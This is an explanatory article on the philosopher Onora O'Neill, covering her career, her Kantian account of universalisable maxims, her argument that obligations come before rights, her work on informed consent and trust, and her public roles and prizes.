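# Onora O'Neill: from Kantian ethics to the House of Lords

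## Who is Onora O'Neill, and how did she come to work on Kant?

Onora O'Neill (born 1941) is a British philosopher who writes on justice, consent and trust, and takes most of her starting points from the ethics of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Alongside her academic career, she has led a Cambridge college, the British Academy and Britain's equality regulator, and she joined the House of Lords in 1999.

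| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Enters Somerville College, Oxford |
| 1969 | PhD, Harvard University |
| 1970s | Teaches at Barnard College, the women's college of Columbia University, New York |
| From 1977 | University of Essex, where she becomes Professor of Philosophy |
| 1992–2006 | Principal of Newnham College, Cambridge |
| 1998–2010 | Chair of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research |
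| 1999 | Life peer (a member of the House of Lords who cannot pass on the title); sits as a crossbencher, outside the party groups |
| 2005–09 | President of the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences |
| 2012–16 | Chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the statutory body that promotes and enforces equality and human rights law in Britain |
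| 2017 | Holberg Prize and Berggruen Prize |

O'Neill was president of the British Academy from 2005 to 2009, according to Times Higher Education's *Interview with Baroness O'Neill* (2017). Somerville College's *Onora O'Neill*, a profile on the college website, incorrectly dates this presidency to 1988–89. She was president of the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London, in those years, according to the Gifford Lectures' *Onora O'Neill*.

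### From history to philosophy

O'Neill comes from Aughafatten in County Antrim but spent part of her childhood in Germany, where her father, the diplomat Con O'Neill, took a job as a liaison officer with the Americans after leaving the army at the end of the war. He later negotiated the UK's entry into the Common Market. She moved to Frankfurt at six and learned German, which she calls "probably helpful for coming to work on Kant" in *What ought we do?*, a 2017 Holberg Prize interview. She says she knew nothing about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the European Convention, which governments were drafting at the time, but she remembers that people still treated duty as the basic idea in ethics.

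At Somerville, O'Neill began with Modern History but soon decided that she was not cut out for it and was more interested in arguments. Her history tutor, Barbara Harvey, sent her to the college's philosophy tutor, Elizabeth Anscombe, who questioned her about causality. O'Neill wrote something on the subject, and Anscombe sent Harvey a one-line note: "this girl is hungry for philosophy". The college let her change to philosophy, psychology and physiology.

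Kant did not appeal to O'Neill at first. In the introduction she added to *Acting on Principle* in 2013, she recalls that Anscombe preferred to leave the chore of teaching Kant to a colleague. So Philippa Foot, another Somerville philosopher, suggested that O'Neill work through the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, the short book of 1785 in which Kant sets out his basic moral test. She read it very carefully, and told the Holberg Prize that her reaction was "Well, done that, no more!"

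Anscombe had her own reasons for avoiding Kant. In her 1958 paper "Modern Moral Philosophy", she argued that any act fits many descriptions. A lie is also a sentence, and may be a kindness or a breach of contract. She thought Kant had overlooked this, so his test for principles was "useless without stipulations as to what shall count" as the relevant description. O'Neill knew the paper when she began her thesis, and she came to see how deeply it had shaped her approach, even though she rejected its conclusion.

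### Harvard and models of rational choice

As a graduate student at Harvard in the late 1960s, O'Neill joined a small seminar taught by Robert Nozick, later famous for his libertarian political philosophy. The group worked through a single book, *Games and Decisions* (1957) by R. D. Luce and H. Raiffa, a survey of the mathematical theory of choice.

A rational choice model starts with a list of an agent's options. The outcome of each option depends on how the world turns out or, in game theory, on what other people choose. The agent ranks the outcomes, and if the rankings are consistent enough, numbers called utilities can represent them. The rational option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a farmer can cut hay today or wait for steadier weather. Cutting today is worth 10 if it stays dry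 and 2 if it rains, waiting is worth 6 either way, and the chance of rain is 30 per cent. The expected utility of cutting today is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than 6, so the farmer should cut. The calculation doesn't consider whether the farmer's preferences are good. Utilitarianism works in much the same way but adds up everybody's welfare, which makes it tempting to think that a method for calculating what to do can also settle what is right.

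The neatness of all this won O'Neill over for a few months, but then she decided that it failed. She thought nobody could list "the options" exhaustively because, as Anscombe had pointed out, the same act can be described in different ways. Cutting the hay today may also be letting down a neighbour, and someone has to decide which description goes on the list. She also thought that calling one option "optimal" relied on "metric, epistemic and other fictions", such as a common scale for very different goods. In *Kant Applied* (2021), she further objected to Howard Burton that "I prefer X" is not, by itself, a very good reason for doing X.

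Her accounts of this period differ in tone. In 2017 she said she had turned to Kant out of "anxiety and revulsion at the implications of models of rational choice". In the calmer *Preface to the original edition* of her first book, from 1975, she also admits to a "brief and strong enthusiasm for utilitarianism" and describes a precision that had charmed her before it came to seem "spurious and hence dangerous".

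A decision theorist could accept most of O'Neill's points and still use decision theory. The farmer has a settled aim and a decent forecast, so the calculation is useful. Her objections count against the more ambitious attempt to reduce all reasoning about action to such calculations and derive an ethics from them.

Even then, she looked to three twentieth-century philosophers, R. M. Hare, Marcus Singer and Kurt Baier, before turning to Kant. They held that a moral principle must in some sense be universal, and she hoped to find in their work a theory that reached substantial conclusions from few assumptions. None of them satisfied her, because an act falls under many principles and they gave no way of telling which one to test. In her 1985 essay *Consistency in action*, she also argued that tests like Singer's and Hare's depend on what people want, so some change in human desires could make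 any act acceptable.

By then, others at Harvard had given her reason to look at Kant again. She had read the *Critique of Pure Reason* under Charles Parsons. As teaching assistant to Stanley Cavell, she had "scurried" to keep up with Kant's book on religion. Most importantly, John Rawls agreed to supervise her thesis. Rawls was then working towards *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which revived political philosophy in English, and he lectured on Kant's ethics throughout his career. O'Neill thinks his teaching changed the study of Kant's ethics as much as his book changed political philosophy. She later disagreed with him about how to build a theory of justice.

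### The thesis and *Acting on Principle*

O'Neill submitted her thesis, *Universalisability*, at the end of 1968. She developed it into *Acting on Principle*, leaving out most of its groundwork on Hare, Singer and Baier, and Columbia University Press published the book in 1975. It appeared under her married name at the time, Onora Nell, and older discussions cite it that way. Cambridge University Press reissued it in 2013 with the 1975 text unchanged. In a review of her much later book *From Principles to Practice*, a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls *Acting on Principle* a landmark, one of the first modern attempts to show rigorously how Kant's test might work in practice.

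In the late 1960s hardly anyone in English-speaking philosophy thought Kant's test could work. Hegel had called Kant's ethics an empty formalism, and John Stuart Mill wrote that Kant failed "almost grotesquely" to derive any actual duty from his principle. Other critics complained of rigourism, meaning that Kant's rules apply regardless of circumstances. O'Neill points out that the charges of emptiness and rigourism cannot both be true, since a principle that prescribes nothing cannot prescribe too rigidly. She claimed that the test can guide action without leading to rigourism.

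O'Neill begins from Anscombe's difficulty, which she calls the problem of relevant descriptions. In the chapter *The problem of relevant act descriptions*, she describes it as a problem of matching acts to principles. Any act falls under indefinitely many principles, and some may pass a test while others fail, so testing just one of them isn't enough to assess the act. Anyone who proposes a test of principles therefore has to say which ones to test.

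Kant's answer, on O'Neill's reading, is the maxim, the principle on which a person acts, which has roughly the form "I will do A if B". Of all the true descriptions of an act, the relevant one is the one under which the agent is doing it, so an onlooker does not choose it.

O'Neill tests maxims against one version of Kant's categorical imperative, which is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. A principle is universalisable when everyone could adopt it and act on it. Kant gives other versions, including the more popular one about treating people as ends and never merely as means, but O'Neill set those aside in 1975 because the formal version is the hardest case. She argues in *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* that if the formal version leads nowhere, one should at least be able to find that out precisely.

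The important word is "can". The agent does not ask whether she would like everyone to act as she does, or whether the results would be good on balance. According to an entry on Kantian ethics in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), reasons for action must be reasons for all, whatever people happen to want. O'Neill puts it more briefly in the Open University's *Kant's moral philosophy*, a recorded interview: "don't make an exception of your own case".

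As for rigourism, a universal principle need not require uniform behaviour. O'Neill (1998) notes in *Universalism in ethics* that "Tell the truth" does not settle what to say, to whom or when. Principles rule out some actions, and people have to judge for themselves among the rest.

### The false promise and the refusal to help

To apply the test, the agent turns "I will do A if B" into "everyone does A if B", and imagines this holding as regularly as a law of nature. Then she looks in two places for a contradiction between that world and her own maxim.

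Kant describes a man who needs money and borrows it on a promise to repay that he does not mean to keep. His maxim is to get money, when he needs it, by promising falsely. If everyone in need of money did this as a matter of course, lenders would soon stop believing such promises, and nobody could get a loan by making one. The man intends to get money by a promise while willing a world in which promises do not get anyone money. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception, because he cannot coherently conceive of his maxim as everyone's. One man can coherently make a lying promise, which works because other people mostly keep theirs.

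Mill thought that arguments of this kind show only that universal lying would have unwelcome results. But the contradiction would be there even if the man were happy to see promising disappear. Mill was right, though, that it is not a contradiction of pure logic, because it depends on the fact that people learn from being cheated.

A person who resolves never to help anyone fails in a different way. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, so there is no contradiction in conception. But Kant holds that someone who wills an end must also will the means indispensable to it, and human beings cannot achieve some of their ends without help from others. Willing universal indifference therefore produces a contradiction in the will, because it means willing that this help be missing while being committed, by having ends, to its being available.

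By 1985 O'Neill had widened the account of rational willing behind this argument. According to Gary Banham's *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (2012), she added that a rational agent also looks for sufficient means, even when they are lacking. The agent must also intend every part of the aim, keep particular plans consistent with one another, and avoid plans whose foreseeable results would defeat their purpose.

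A tough person might say that he will drop any project that turns out to need someone else's help. It is hard to show that he contradicts himself. O'Neill's best answer is that hardly anyone could stick to this, because people don't know in advance which of their ends will need help, and they cannot simply drop some ends, such as recovering from an illness. The argument is therefore strong for human beings as they are, but weaker as a claim about every conceivable rational agent.

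So far the test only rules out maxims. To derive a positive duty, O'Neill pairs each maxim with a contrary, a maxim that could not be universal at the same time. Kahn sets out the rules in *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests*. If a maxim passes and its contrary fails, acting on the maxim is a duty. "To help others" passes and "never to help anyone" fails, so there is a duty to help, though only some people and some of the time. Such a duty is an imperfect obligation, which no particular person can claim as a right. If both pass, as with buying clockwork trains and never buying them, the agent may do either.

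O'Neill says the same if both fail. Her example is buying clockwork trains but never selling them. Not everyone can do that, because every purchase needs a seller. Selling without ever buying fails too, yet nobody thinks a toy collector does wrong.

Kahn objects that a maxim has endless contraries and that they give conflicting results, as the train example shows. If we pair "buy but never sell" with "sell but never buy", collecting is permissible, but if we pair it with "never buy", which passes, collecting is forbidden. One could require a maxim to pass the test against every contrary before it counts as a duty, but Kahn says nobody could ever finish testing.

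In the Open University interview, O'Neill explains universalisability with the example of a slave master, who cannot will his principle for everyone because masters need slaves. The toy collector's case has exactly the same structure, so something else must distinguish the two. The most likely candidate is the account of maxims she gave in 1985 in reply to a different objection.

### Maxims that are too specific

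The objection is that any act seems to pass the test if its maxim is detailed enough. A man who needs money could describe his maxim as making a false promise when he is a left-handed piano tuner in Leeds with the rent due on 9 March. If everyone who fits that description lies, only one person lies, so lenders notice nothing and the promise still works.

O'Neill replies that this is not the man's maxim. Maxims are underlying principles, not the many specific intentions a person forms in carrying them out. The piano tuner would also have lied on 10 March, or in Hull, so these details are true of his act but play no part in his reasons for it. Without them, his principle is to get money by deceit, which fails the test. The same distinction helps with the trains. "Buy but never sell" is a surface description of what a collector does, and the underlying principle is probably something harmless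 about enjoying a hobby. The slave master's underlying principle is to coerce people, which he could not act on if others successfully acted on it against him.

The reply succeeds against the trick it was meant for, because a maxim is a fact about the agent that he cannot change by rewording it. It does less well against someone whose principle really is narrow, such as a person who, as a settled policy, breaks promises made to the dying when no one else has heard them. This maxim contains no irrelevant names or dates, and the detail about secrecy matters. If everyone followed it, the dying might go on trusting promises, since no broken one would ever come to light. A Kantian can insist that a universal law would be common knowledge, or that the underlying principle is simply deceit. But the second answer needs a rule for how general the underlying principle should be, and O'Neill's distinction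 does not supply one. A reader of Banham's article asked him what exactly the underlying aim is in a case of deception. Banham answered that it is a general view of which means are permissible for which ends, which still leaves open how general that view should be.

People also don't always know their own maxims. Banham accepts that an agent may be unable to name her maxim when asked, and that others have to infer it from several of her actions. O'Neill can accept this because, on her reading, the test is mainly for people deciding what to do themselves, and someone who rewords her maxim just to pass deceives only herself. Judging another person's conduct by the test is harder, since the judge must first work out what principle that person was acting on.

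## What did she argue as an academic, and what were her prizes for?

O'Neill taught at Barnard College from 1970 to 1977, first as an assistant and then as an associate professor. In 1975 she published *Acting on Principle* and an article on famine, "Lifeboat Earth". For the next forty years, one of her main subjects remained what people in rich countries owe to hungry people far away.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin had recently compared rich countries to lifeboats that would sink if they took in the poor. O'Neill imagined a boat with six survivors and enough provisions to last them all until rescue. She argued that if some of them keep the water from one passenger and he dies of thirst, they have killed him and not merely let him die. She thought the earth still had enough for everybody, so people whose investments or policies led to famine deaths might be killing too. This argument began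 from the right not to be killed without justification, but within about ten years O'Neill had decided that rights were the wrong place to begin.

By then she was at Essex, where she had moved in 1977. She told Times Higher Education in 2020 that on her return from America she felt embarrassed to have published so much already ("how vulgar!"). Former students told Paul Younger, who gave the speech at her honorary degree ceremony at Newcastle University, about a postgraduate party that she attended in a T-shirt with the slogan "Kantians do it from duty!" Accounts differ on her rank when she arrived at Essex. Somerville College says she started as Professor of Philosophy. But the British Academy's profile of its former president, *Baroness Onora O'Neill*, lists her Essex posts as lecturer, senior lecturer, reader and then professor. Younger's speech, *Onora Sylvia O’Neill DCL*, also lists her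 first post there as lecturer, and the biography in the University of Bergen's *Filosof Onora O'Neill* dates the chair to 1987. So she was a professor for only the last five of her fifteen years at Essex, and *Faces of Hunger* (1986) came out before her promotion.

O'Neill also published *Constructions of Reason* (1989) while at Essex. She published *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) and *Bounds of Justice* (2000) while Principal of Newnham. From 2003 she was also Cambridge's Honorary Professor of Ethics and Political Philosophy.

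### Obligations before rights

Utilitarians had already written a good deal about famine when O'Neill began *Faces of Hunger*. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries should give until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparably important. Hardin also reasoned from consequences, but he opposed food aid because he expected it to cause bigger famines later. O'Neill took disagreements like this as a sign that reasoning from consequences requires forecasts that nobody has. Human rights seemed a firmer basis for argument, but she found a gap in that approach too.

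The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises a right to food. A woman whose crop has failed has this right under the treaty, but it is hard to say who owes her the food. Her neighbours may have nothing either, and her government may be too poor or too corrupt to help. A farmer in Kansas has grain, but he can't feed all the millions of hungry people. Until somebody settles who must supply what to whom, she can't claim food from anyone or accuse anyone of violating her right.

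O'Neill thinks a right not to be tortured is different because everyone can refrain from torturing everyone else at the same time, so there is no need to share out the duty. A victim can know who wronged her even in a country without a working court. In *Towards Justice and Virtue*, O'Neill concludes that institutions help to enforce such liberty rights, whereas a right to goods or services does not exist until institutions have allocated the work of providing them.

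In remarks for the Holberg Prize in 2017, O'Neill said that the usual answer, that the state owes people food, is not enough, because rogue states do not want to secure human rights and weak states cannot. She would rather ask "who ought to do what for whom?" In her later essays she argues that companies, aid agencies and international bodies can also have obligations of justice, especially where the state has failed.

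She also objects to starting from rights because some duties have no matching right and so are overlooked. In her 1988 essay on children's rights, she gives the example of cold or fanatical parents, who may feed, clothe and school a child and violate none of the child's rights, but can still blight her childhood. Asking only what the child can claim would miss this failure, which is obvious once we ask what parents ought to do. In the same 2020 interview with Times Higher Education, O'Neill applied the point to social media. She thought people argued about the right to privacy and paid too little attention to the duty to use data responsibly, so they overlooked that the system was "giving anonymity to the powerful".

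### Can a right exist before anyone owes it?

In "Elements of a Theory of Human Rights" (2004), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that human rights are ethical demands that can exist before any law or institution, and that they often give people their reason for creating one. If a right existed only once its institutions did, campaigners could not appeal to it when calling for those institutions. Sen also denies that every right needs a precisely assigned duty. His example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when, according to newspapers at the time, neighbours heard the attack and did nothing. Sen says that the murderer broke a definite duty, while the neighbours broke a looser duty to give reasonable consideration to what they could do to help. He thinks looser duties like this are enough to support a right.

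The legal philosopher John Tasioulas objects to O'Neill's order of explanation. In "The Moral Reality of Human Rights" (2007) he follows Joseph Raz, for whom a person has a right when one of her interests is important enough to put others under a duty. The right therefore explains the duty. Raz pointed out that we can know every child has a right to education before we know who must provide it. Tasioulas adds that liberty rights are not as different as O'Neill makes out, since protecting people from torture requires police, courts and taxes, and somebody has to allocate those duties too.

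O'Neill's fullest argument about rights and obligations is in "The Dark Side of Human Rights" (2005). Human rights are either norms or aspirations. If they are norms, somebody must be obliged to meet them. If they are aspirations, then when people go hungry nobody has breached an obligation, nobody is to blame and nobody owes redress, which supporters of human rights do not want to say. She treats the duty to enforce a right, through police and courts, as additional to the duty to respect it. A torturer violates his victim's right even where there are no police, but when food isn't delivered and delivering it was nobody's job, nobody can be identified as having violated a right.

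O'Neill can accept much of what Sen says about the Genovese case. She thinks that the neighbours, like rich people who don't help in a famine, do wrong by failing in an imperfect obligation, the duty not to be indifferent to people in need. But she denies that a particular hungry person can claim this help from a particular stranger, who might reasonably have helped somebody else. She seems right about that, and the point matters to anyone trying to get food delivered. But it doesn't follow that the hungry have no right. Tasioulas can say that they already have one, and that it gives everyone able to help a reason to agree on who will do what, though it is not yet a claim against anyone by name. O'Neill would have to show that this is not a right, and her argument from blame and redress shows only that it is a much less useful one.

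### A puzzle about "perfect duties"

In the 2020 interview, O'Neill complained that the emphasis on rights had led people to neglect "what were traditionally called perfect duties – civility, decency, truthfulness, honesty". This looks like a slip, because in *Towards Justice and Virtue* perfect obligations are the ones with matching rights. By that classification, we would expect a culture of rights to neglect imperfect duties.

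However, she drew the line differently in a comment for the Judicial Power Project, written after she left the EHRC. She says that human rights documents ignore two groups of duties: perfect duties that individuals cannot claim, such as fairness, and all imperfect duties, such as generosity. This is closer to Kant, who defines a perfect duty in the *Groundwork* as one that allows no exceptions to suit our inclinations. He counts truthfulness as perfect because we may not choose when to lie, and his definition doesn't depend on whether anybody has a right to the truth.

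The interviewer may therefore have heard her correctly. Truthfulness and honesty are perfect duties in Kant's sense, but in the sense used in her books they are imperfect obligations whenever no particular person can claim them. Civility and decency are harder to class as perfect duties, because people have a good deal of latitude in how to be civil. Her argument holds under either label, because it requires only that there are some duties nobody can claim.

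### Reasons that everyone could follow

Anyone who puts obligations first has to say where they come from. O'Neill did not want to appeal to divine commands or to moral facts that some people claim to perceive, because those who don't already accept them have no reason to listen. She also rejected preferences as a basis, for the reasons that had put her off rational choice at Harvard. Her alternative is constructivism, the view that we justify ethical principles through a procedure of reasoning rather than discover them as independent moral facts. She also used constructivism to address the question she told the University of Bergen was central to her early work on Kant, "how reasoning could bear on action".

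In *Constructions of Reason* she goes further and says that Kant thought of reason itself this way. No rules for thinking come with their own authority. People share a world, but they do not automatically agree, and they have no common master to tell them what to think. If one of them wants to give the others a reason, it has to be one they could follow. O'Neill believes that the authority of reason consists in this requirement, and that the categorical imperative is the same requirement applied to action. As she put it in 2020, "I have to choose something everybody could follow."

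To follow a reason, people must be able to understand it, and if it is a reason for acting, they must also be able to adopt it as their own principle. They need not agree with it. O'Neill often discusses an example from Kant's essay "What is Enlightenment?" (1784). A clergyman preaching to his congregation argues from the doctrines of his church. Kant calls this a private use of reason, however large the congregation, because the argument assumes an authority that outsiders do not recognise. When the same man writes as a scholar about what is wrong with those doctrines, for readers anywhere, he cannot rely on that authority, and Kant calls this a public use of reason.

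O'Neill made a similar criticism of the historian Noel Malcolm in her comment for the Judicial Power Project. Malcolm proposed to justify human rights as limits on state power that a democracy needs. O'Neill answered that this gives no reason to accept human rights to societies that are not democracies and do not want to be. "Justifications are easier when intended only for an internal audience", she wrote, "but at some cost." She added that even a democracy may lack order or the rule of law. If Malcolm replied that such a place is not really a democracy, his argument would convince only countries that had already done most of what human rights require.

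*Towards Justice and Virtue* derives duties from the requirement that a principle be one everyone could act on. Suppose everyone tried to live by a principle of injuring others. Some would succeed, and their victims would be unable to act on the principle, so it cannot be a principle for everyone. Rejecting injury is therefore a matter of justice. A principle of indifference fails because, as Kant argued, people cannot do without one another's help. Rejecting indifference leads to duties of virtue, which are imperfect. O'Neill wanted to show that justice and virtue have the same source, at a time when many philosophers wrote about one and ignored the other.

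She also needs to say who "everyone" includes, and she works this out from what people already take for granted when they act. A clothing company that buys cotton from a distant village relies on the villagers to plan, bargain and keep agreements, so it cannot consistently say that they do not count when it asks what it owes to whom. Because trade, migration and war connect so many people, the argument applies across most borders. In *Bounds of Justice*, O'Neill notes that Kant too thought a full account of justice had to be cosmopolitan, and that many recent "Kantian" writers treat state boundaries as more absolute than he did.

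Requiring reasons to be intelligible excludes very little. A mugger who says "your wallet or your life" gives a reason that his victim understands perfectly well. Ruling it out depends mostly on whether everyone could adopt the mugger's principle, which is the universalisability test again, with the same difficulty about how general a principle should be. Another difficult case is the man who is content to preach to his own followers. O'Neill can tell him that what he says gives outsiders no reason to agree, but he may not mind. She has acknowledged that this part is hard. When Times Higher Education asked her in 2017 about her achievements, she said that she had probably cared most about arguments she found "recalcitrant yet important", such as saying something convincing about standards of reasoning "without begging the question".

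### Idealisation and abstraction

Rawls called himself a constructivist too. In his theory, the principles of justice are those that people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Many critics complained that such a theory is too abstract to fit real people. O'Neill shared their suspicion of the theory but disagreed that it was too abstract. She set out her own objection in her presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, which she reprinted in *Constructions of Reason*.

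Abstraction means leaving things out. A physicist who works out how long a ball takes to roll down a slope ignores its colour, and the answer is correct for balls of every colour. All reasoning does this, and O'Neill sees no harm in it. She uses the word "idealisation" for assuming something false. If the physicist assumes that there is no friction, the answer is strictly true only of slopes without friction, which do not exist. The false assumption need not be flattering, and one of O'Neill's standard examples is "rational economic man", the chooser in the models she had studied at Harvard.

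Rawls assumes a closed society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he calls this "a considerable abstraction" and says it lets him concentrate on the main questions. It is an idealisation by O'Neill's definition, since every actual society has migrants, foreign trade and neighbours. The difference matters because Rawls builds his theory of justice on this assumption. He works out principles for sharing wealth among fellow citizens, but in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he asks for much less between countries, mainly a duty to help struggling societies until they can run decent institutions. Someone who had started with open borders and world markets might not have treated justice at home as a separate and prior question.

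O'Neill (1993), in *Justice, gender and international boundaries*, tests the distinction between abstraction and idealisation on poor women in vulnerable economies. She argues that writers on sovereignty idealise state boundaries, that writers on women's issues idealise people's independence, and that a poor woman in a poor country suffers from both mistakes. Such a woman might sew shirts at home for the only buyer in the district and have three children to feed. A theory of fair contracts can leave out her religion and her taste in music and still apply to her. But if the theory assumes that both parties can walk away from a bad offer, it doesn't describe her, and a wage she accepted because she could not refuse may count as fair. O'Neill would ask whether she could really have refused or renegotiated the arrangement. That question is just as abstract, since one can ask it of anybody, but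 it doesn't presuppose a freedom she lacks.

A follower of Rawls will say that political philosophers may leave out complications at first and put them back later, as physicists do with friction. That defence is reasonable if they do put them back and then revise their first answer where they should. Readers can use O'Neill's distinction to identify the false premises and check which of Rawls's conclusions depend on them, but the distinction cannot show by itself that those conclusions are wrong. Other philosophers have found it useful, including Charles Mills, who drew on it in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005) to argue that political philosophers who start by assuming a just society have made racial oppression hard to see.

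### The prizes

O'Neill's three largest academic honours came within about two years of one another, after she had retired from Newnham.

| Prize | Year | Awarding body | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Kant Prize | 2015 | Kant-Gesellschaft (Kant Society), with money from the Fritz Thyssen Foundation | Not stated |
| Holberg Prize | 2017 | Holberg Prize, which the Norwegian parliament established in 2003 | 4.5 million Norwegian kroner (about £430,000) |
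| Berggruen Prize for Philosophy & Culture | 2017 | Berggruen Institute | $1 million |

The Kant Prize was for her scholarship on Kant's practical and political philosophy. She received it at a congress of Kant specialists in Vienna on 24 September 2015 (University of Vienna, 2015).

The Holberg Prize committee, led by Pratap Bhanu Mehta, gave broader grounds. Starting with her work on Kant, it praised *Acting on Principle* for a new account of how morality relates to rationality and *Constructions of Reason* for the idea that reasoning means making ourselves intelligible to others. It credited *Faces of Hunger* and *Bounds of Justice* with changing how people understand obligations in an unequal world, and also cited her work on bioethics and trust and her public posts. Times Higher Education's *Philosopher Onora O’Neill wins £430k Holberg Prize* (2017) reported the award on 14 March, and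 Crown Prince Haakon presented it in Bergen in June. O'Neill said the award had strengthened her sense that she "may not be a voice crying in the wilderness".

The Berggruen jury chose her from more than 500 nominees. According to the Berggruen Institute's *$1 Million Annual Berggruen Prize for Philosophy & Culture* (2017), the prize goes to thinkers whose ideas have shaped "human self-understanding and advancement", and the institute stressed that she had combined theory with public service. It named her books on justice and hunger but not *Acting on Principle* or *Constructions of Reason*. Kwame Anthony Appiah chaired the jury, which included Amartya Sen, who had disagreed with her for years about whether rights can come before duties.

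In 2025 political theorists in the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) founded an annual book prize in her name. ECPR's *Call for Nominations*, from December of that year, invites recent books in political theory from every tradition and says the prize is named after her because she has combined scholarship with work on public policy. The winner receives £250 and a panel discussion of the book at the consortium's annual conference.

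## What did she do at the head of public institutions?

### Newnham College

O'Neill was Principal of Newnham, a Cambridge college for women, from 1992 to 2006. The head of a Cambridge college chairs its meetings and speaks for it in the university, but the fellows vote on whom to elect and what to build. Newnham continued to admit only women during her tenure and opened a library extension in 2004. College meetings are private, so outsiders can't tell which decisions she pressed for.

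Her seat on Cambridge's Council brought more awkward publicity. The university had wasted millions of pounds on Capsa, a bungled new accounting system, and the Council, as the main governing body, took the blame. Baty reported in *In the news* (2002) that when the BBC chose O'Neill to lecture on trust and accountability, some dons remarked that she was well qualified. Baty doesn't suggest that she had run the project herself.

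### The bioethics bodies

O'Neill was a member of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and chaired it from 1996 to 1998. The Nuffield Foundation had set up the Council in 1991 to examine ethical questions in medicine and biology. The Council has no legal powers. It appoints working parties to take evidence and publish recommendations for ministers and doctors. In 1998, a group led by the psychiatrist Fiona Caldicott finished the main report from O'Neill's time as chair, on mental disorders and genetics. The group advised against testing people for genes that only slightly raise the risk of mental illness, unless the patient would clearly benefit.

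O'Neill was a member and, towards the end, acting chair of the Human Genetics Advisory Commission, a government body that advised ministers from 1996 to 1999. In 1997 the commission recommended that insurers stop asking for genetic test results for at least two years. Ministers instead set up a committee to decide which tests insurers could use. In 1998 the commission and the regulator of fertility clinics recommended keeping the ban on cloning babies but considering research on cloned embryos to develop treatments. Parliament allowed that research in 2001.

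### What informed consent can do

In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), which grew out of her 2001 Gifford Lectures, O'Neill questioned the way doctors usually defend informed consent, which is that it respects the patient's autonomy. Informed consent means agreement by someone who understands what they are agreeing to. Cases such as genetic testing make it hard to base medical ethics on consent, because a test on one woman also reveals something about her sister, who may never have agreed to it.

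In *New cynics will never flourish* (2002), a review of the book, the philosopher Mary Warnock explained that O'Neill begins by comparing medicine with the environment. Nobody thinks a factory owner's wish to tip chemicals into a river counts for much against the common good. In medicine, people treat individual choice as nearly decisive, even in decisions about having children, although the child has no say and will live with the result. O'Neill also applies her argument about rights to having children. If a woman has a right to a child, it isn't clear who has a duty to ensure she gets one.

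The word "autonomy" is part of the trouble. Some people use it to mean choosing spontaneously and others to mean choosing after careful thought, and O'Neill doubts that either is valuable enough to support a whole ethics. She replaces it with Kant's "principled autonomy", which means acting on principles that everyone could adopt. Deceiving and coercing people both fail that test. She concludes that consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person who gave it, so it matters just as much when someone chooses thoughtlessly. For example, a man who always has the same haircut hasn't deliberated about it, but he would still object if a barber held him down and gave him a Mohican.

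In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), O'Neill and the philosopher Neil Manson describe consent as a waiver. Cutting someone open is normally a serious assault, but a patient who agrees to an operation waives the prohibition for one surgeon and one purpose. The duty not to injure people therefore comes first, and consent only makes exceptions to it. Individual consent also can't settle decisions that necessarily apply to a whole group. A town, for example, can't add fluoride to its water only for the residents who consent.

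Hospitals have often responded to scandals by giving patients longer consent forms. In 2001 an inquiry found that pathologists at Alder Hey children's hospital in Liverpool had kept organs from dead children. Some parents had agreed to the hospital keeping "tissue" without understanding that this could mean a heart. Manson and O'Neill would say that the parents agreed to what was done under one description but not under another, though both were true. The hospital could add "including whole organs" to the form, but any act fits many descriptions, as Anscombe pointed out, and nobody can list them all. Complete disclosure is therefore impossible, and a form that attempts it becomes too long to understand.

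Manson and O'Neill also reject the idea of information as something a doctor simply hands over. Telling a patient something succeeds only if she can follow it and judge whether to believe it. They would rather ask whether the doctor told this patient what mattered to her decision, accurately and in words she understood, and whether she could ask for more information or change her mind.

A case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2015 is a good test of this. Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left severely disabled. Nobody had lied to Montgomery or forced her, so it is hard to see what was wrong if consent only has to rule out deception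 and coercion. Manson and O'Neill can answer that the doctor failed to communicate something relevant. But it was relevant because of what Montgomery herself cared about, so respect for a patient's own choices seems to matter more than O'Neill's account at first suggests. The judges' view of disclosure was close to O'Neill's. They required doctors to discuss the risks that matter to the patient, and added that bombarding her with technical detail does not satisfy that duty.

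### *A Question of Trust*

In spring 2002, O'Neill gave the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series for a general audience. She doubted both the claim that Britain was in a "crisis of trust" and the claim that institutions should respond by becoming more accountable and more open.

The evidence for a crisis came mainly from opinion polls. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from the lectures, O'Neill objects that pollsters ask whether people trust doctors or teachers in general, when real trust is more selective. She might trust her GP with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. People's actions also often contradict their answers. They tell pollsters they don't trust hospital consultants, then get cross when their operations are delayed.

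To the objection that people rely on things they distrust because they have no alternative, O'Neill answers that people who really distrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, and most don't bother. Where people can't opt out, she accepts that their behaviour is poor evidence of trust, but thinks it is equally poor evidence of mistrust. The only evidence left is what people say, and they can say they mistrust something without giving anything up. She concludes that Britain had a "culture of suspicion", and that nobody had shown that people trusted less or that professionals had become less trustworthy.

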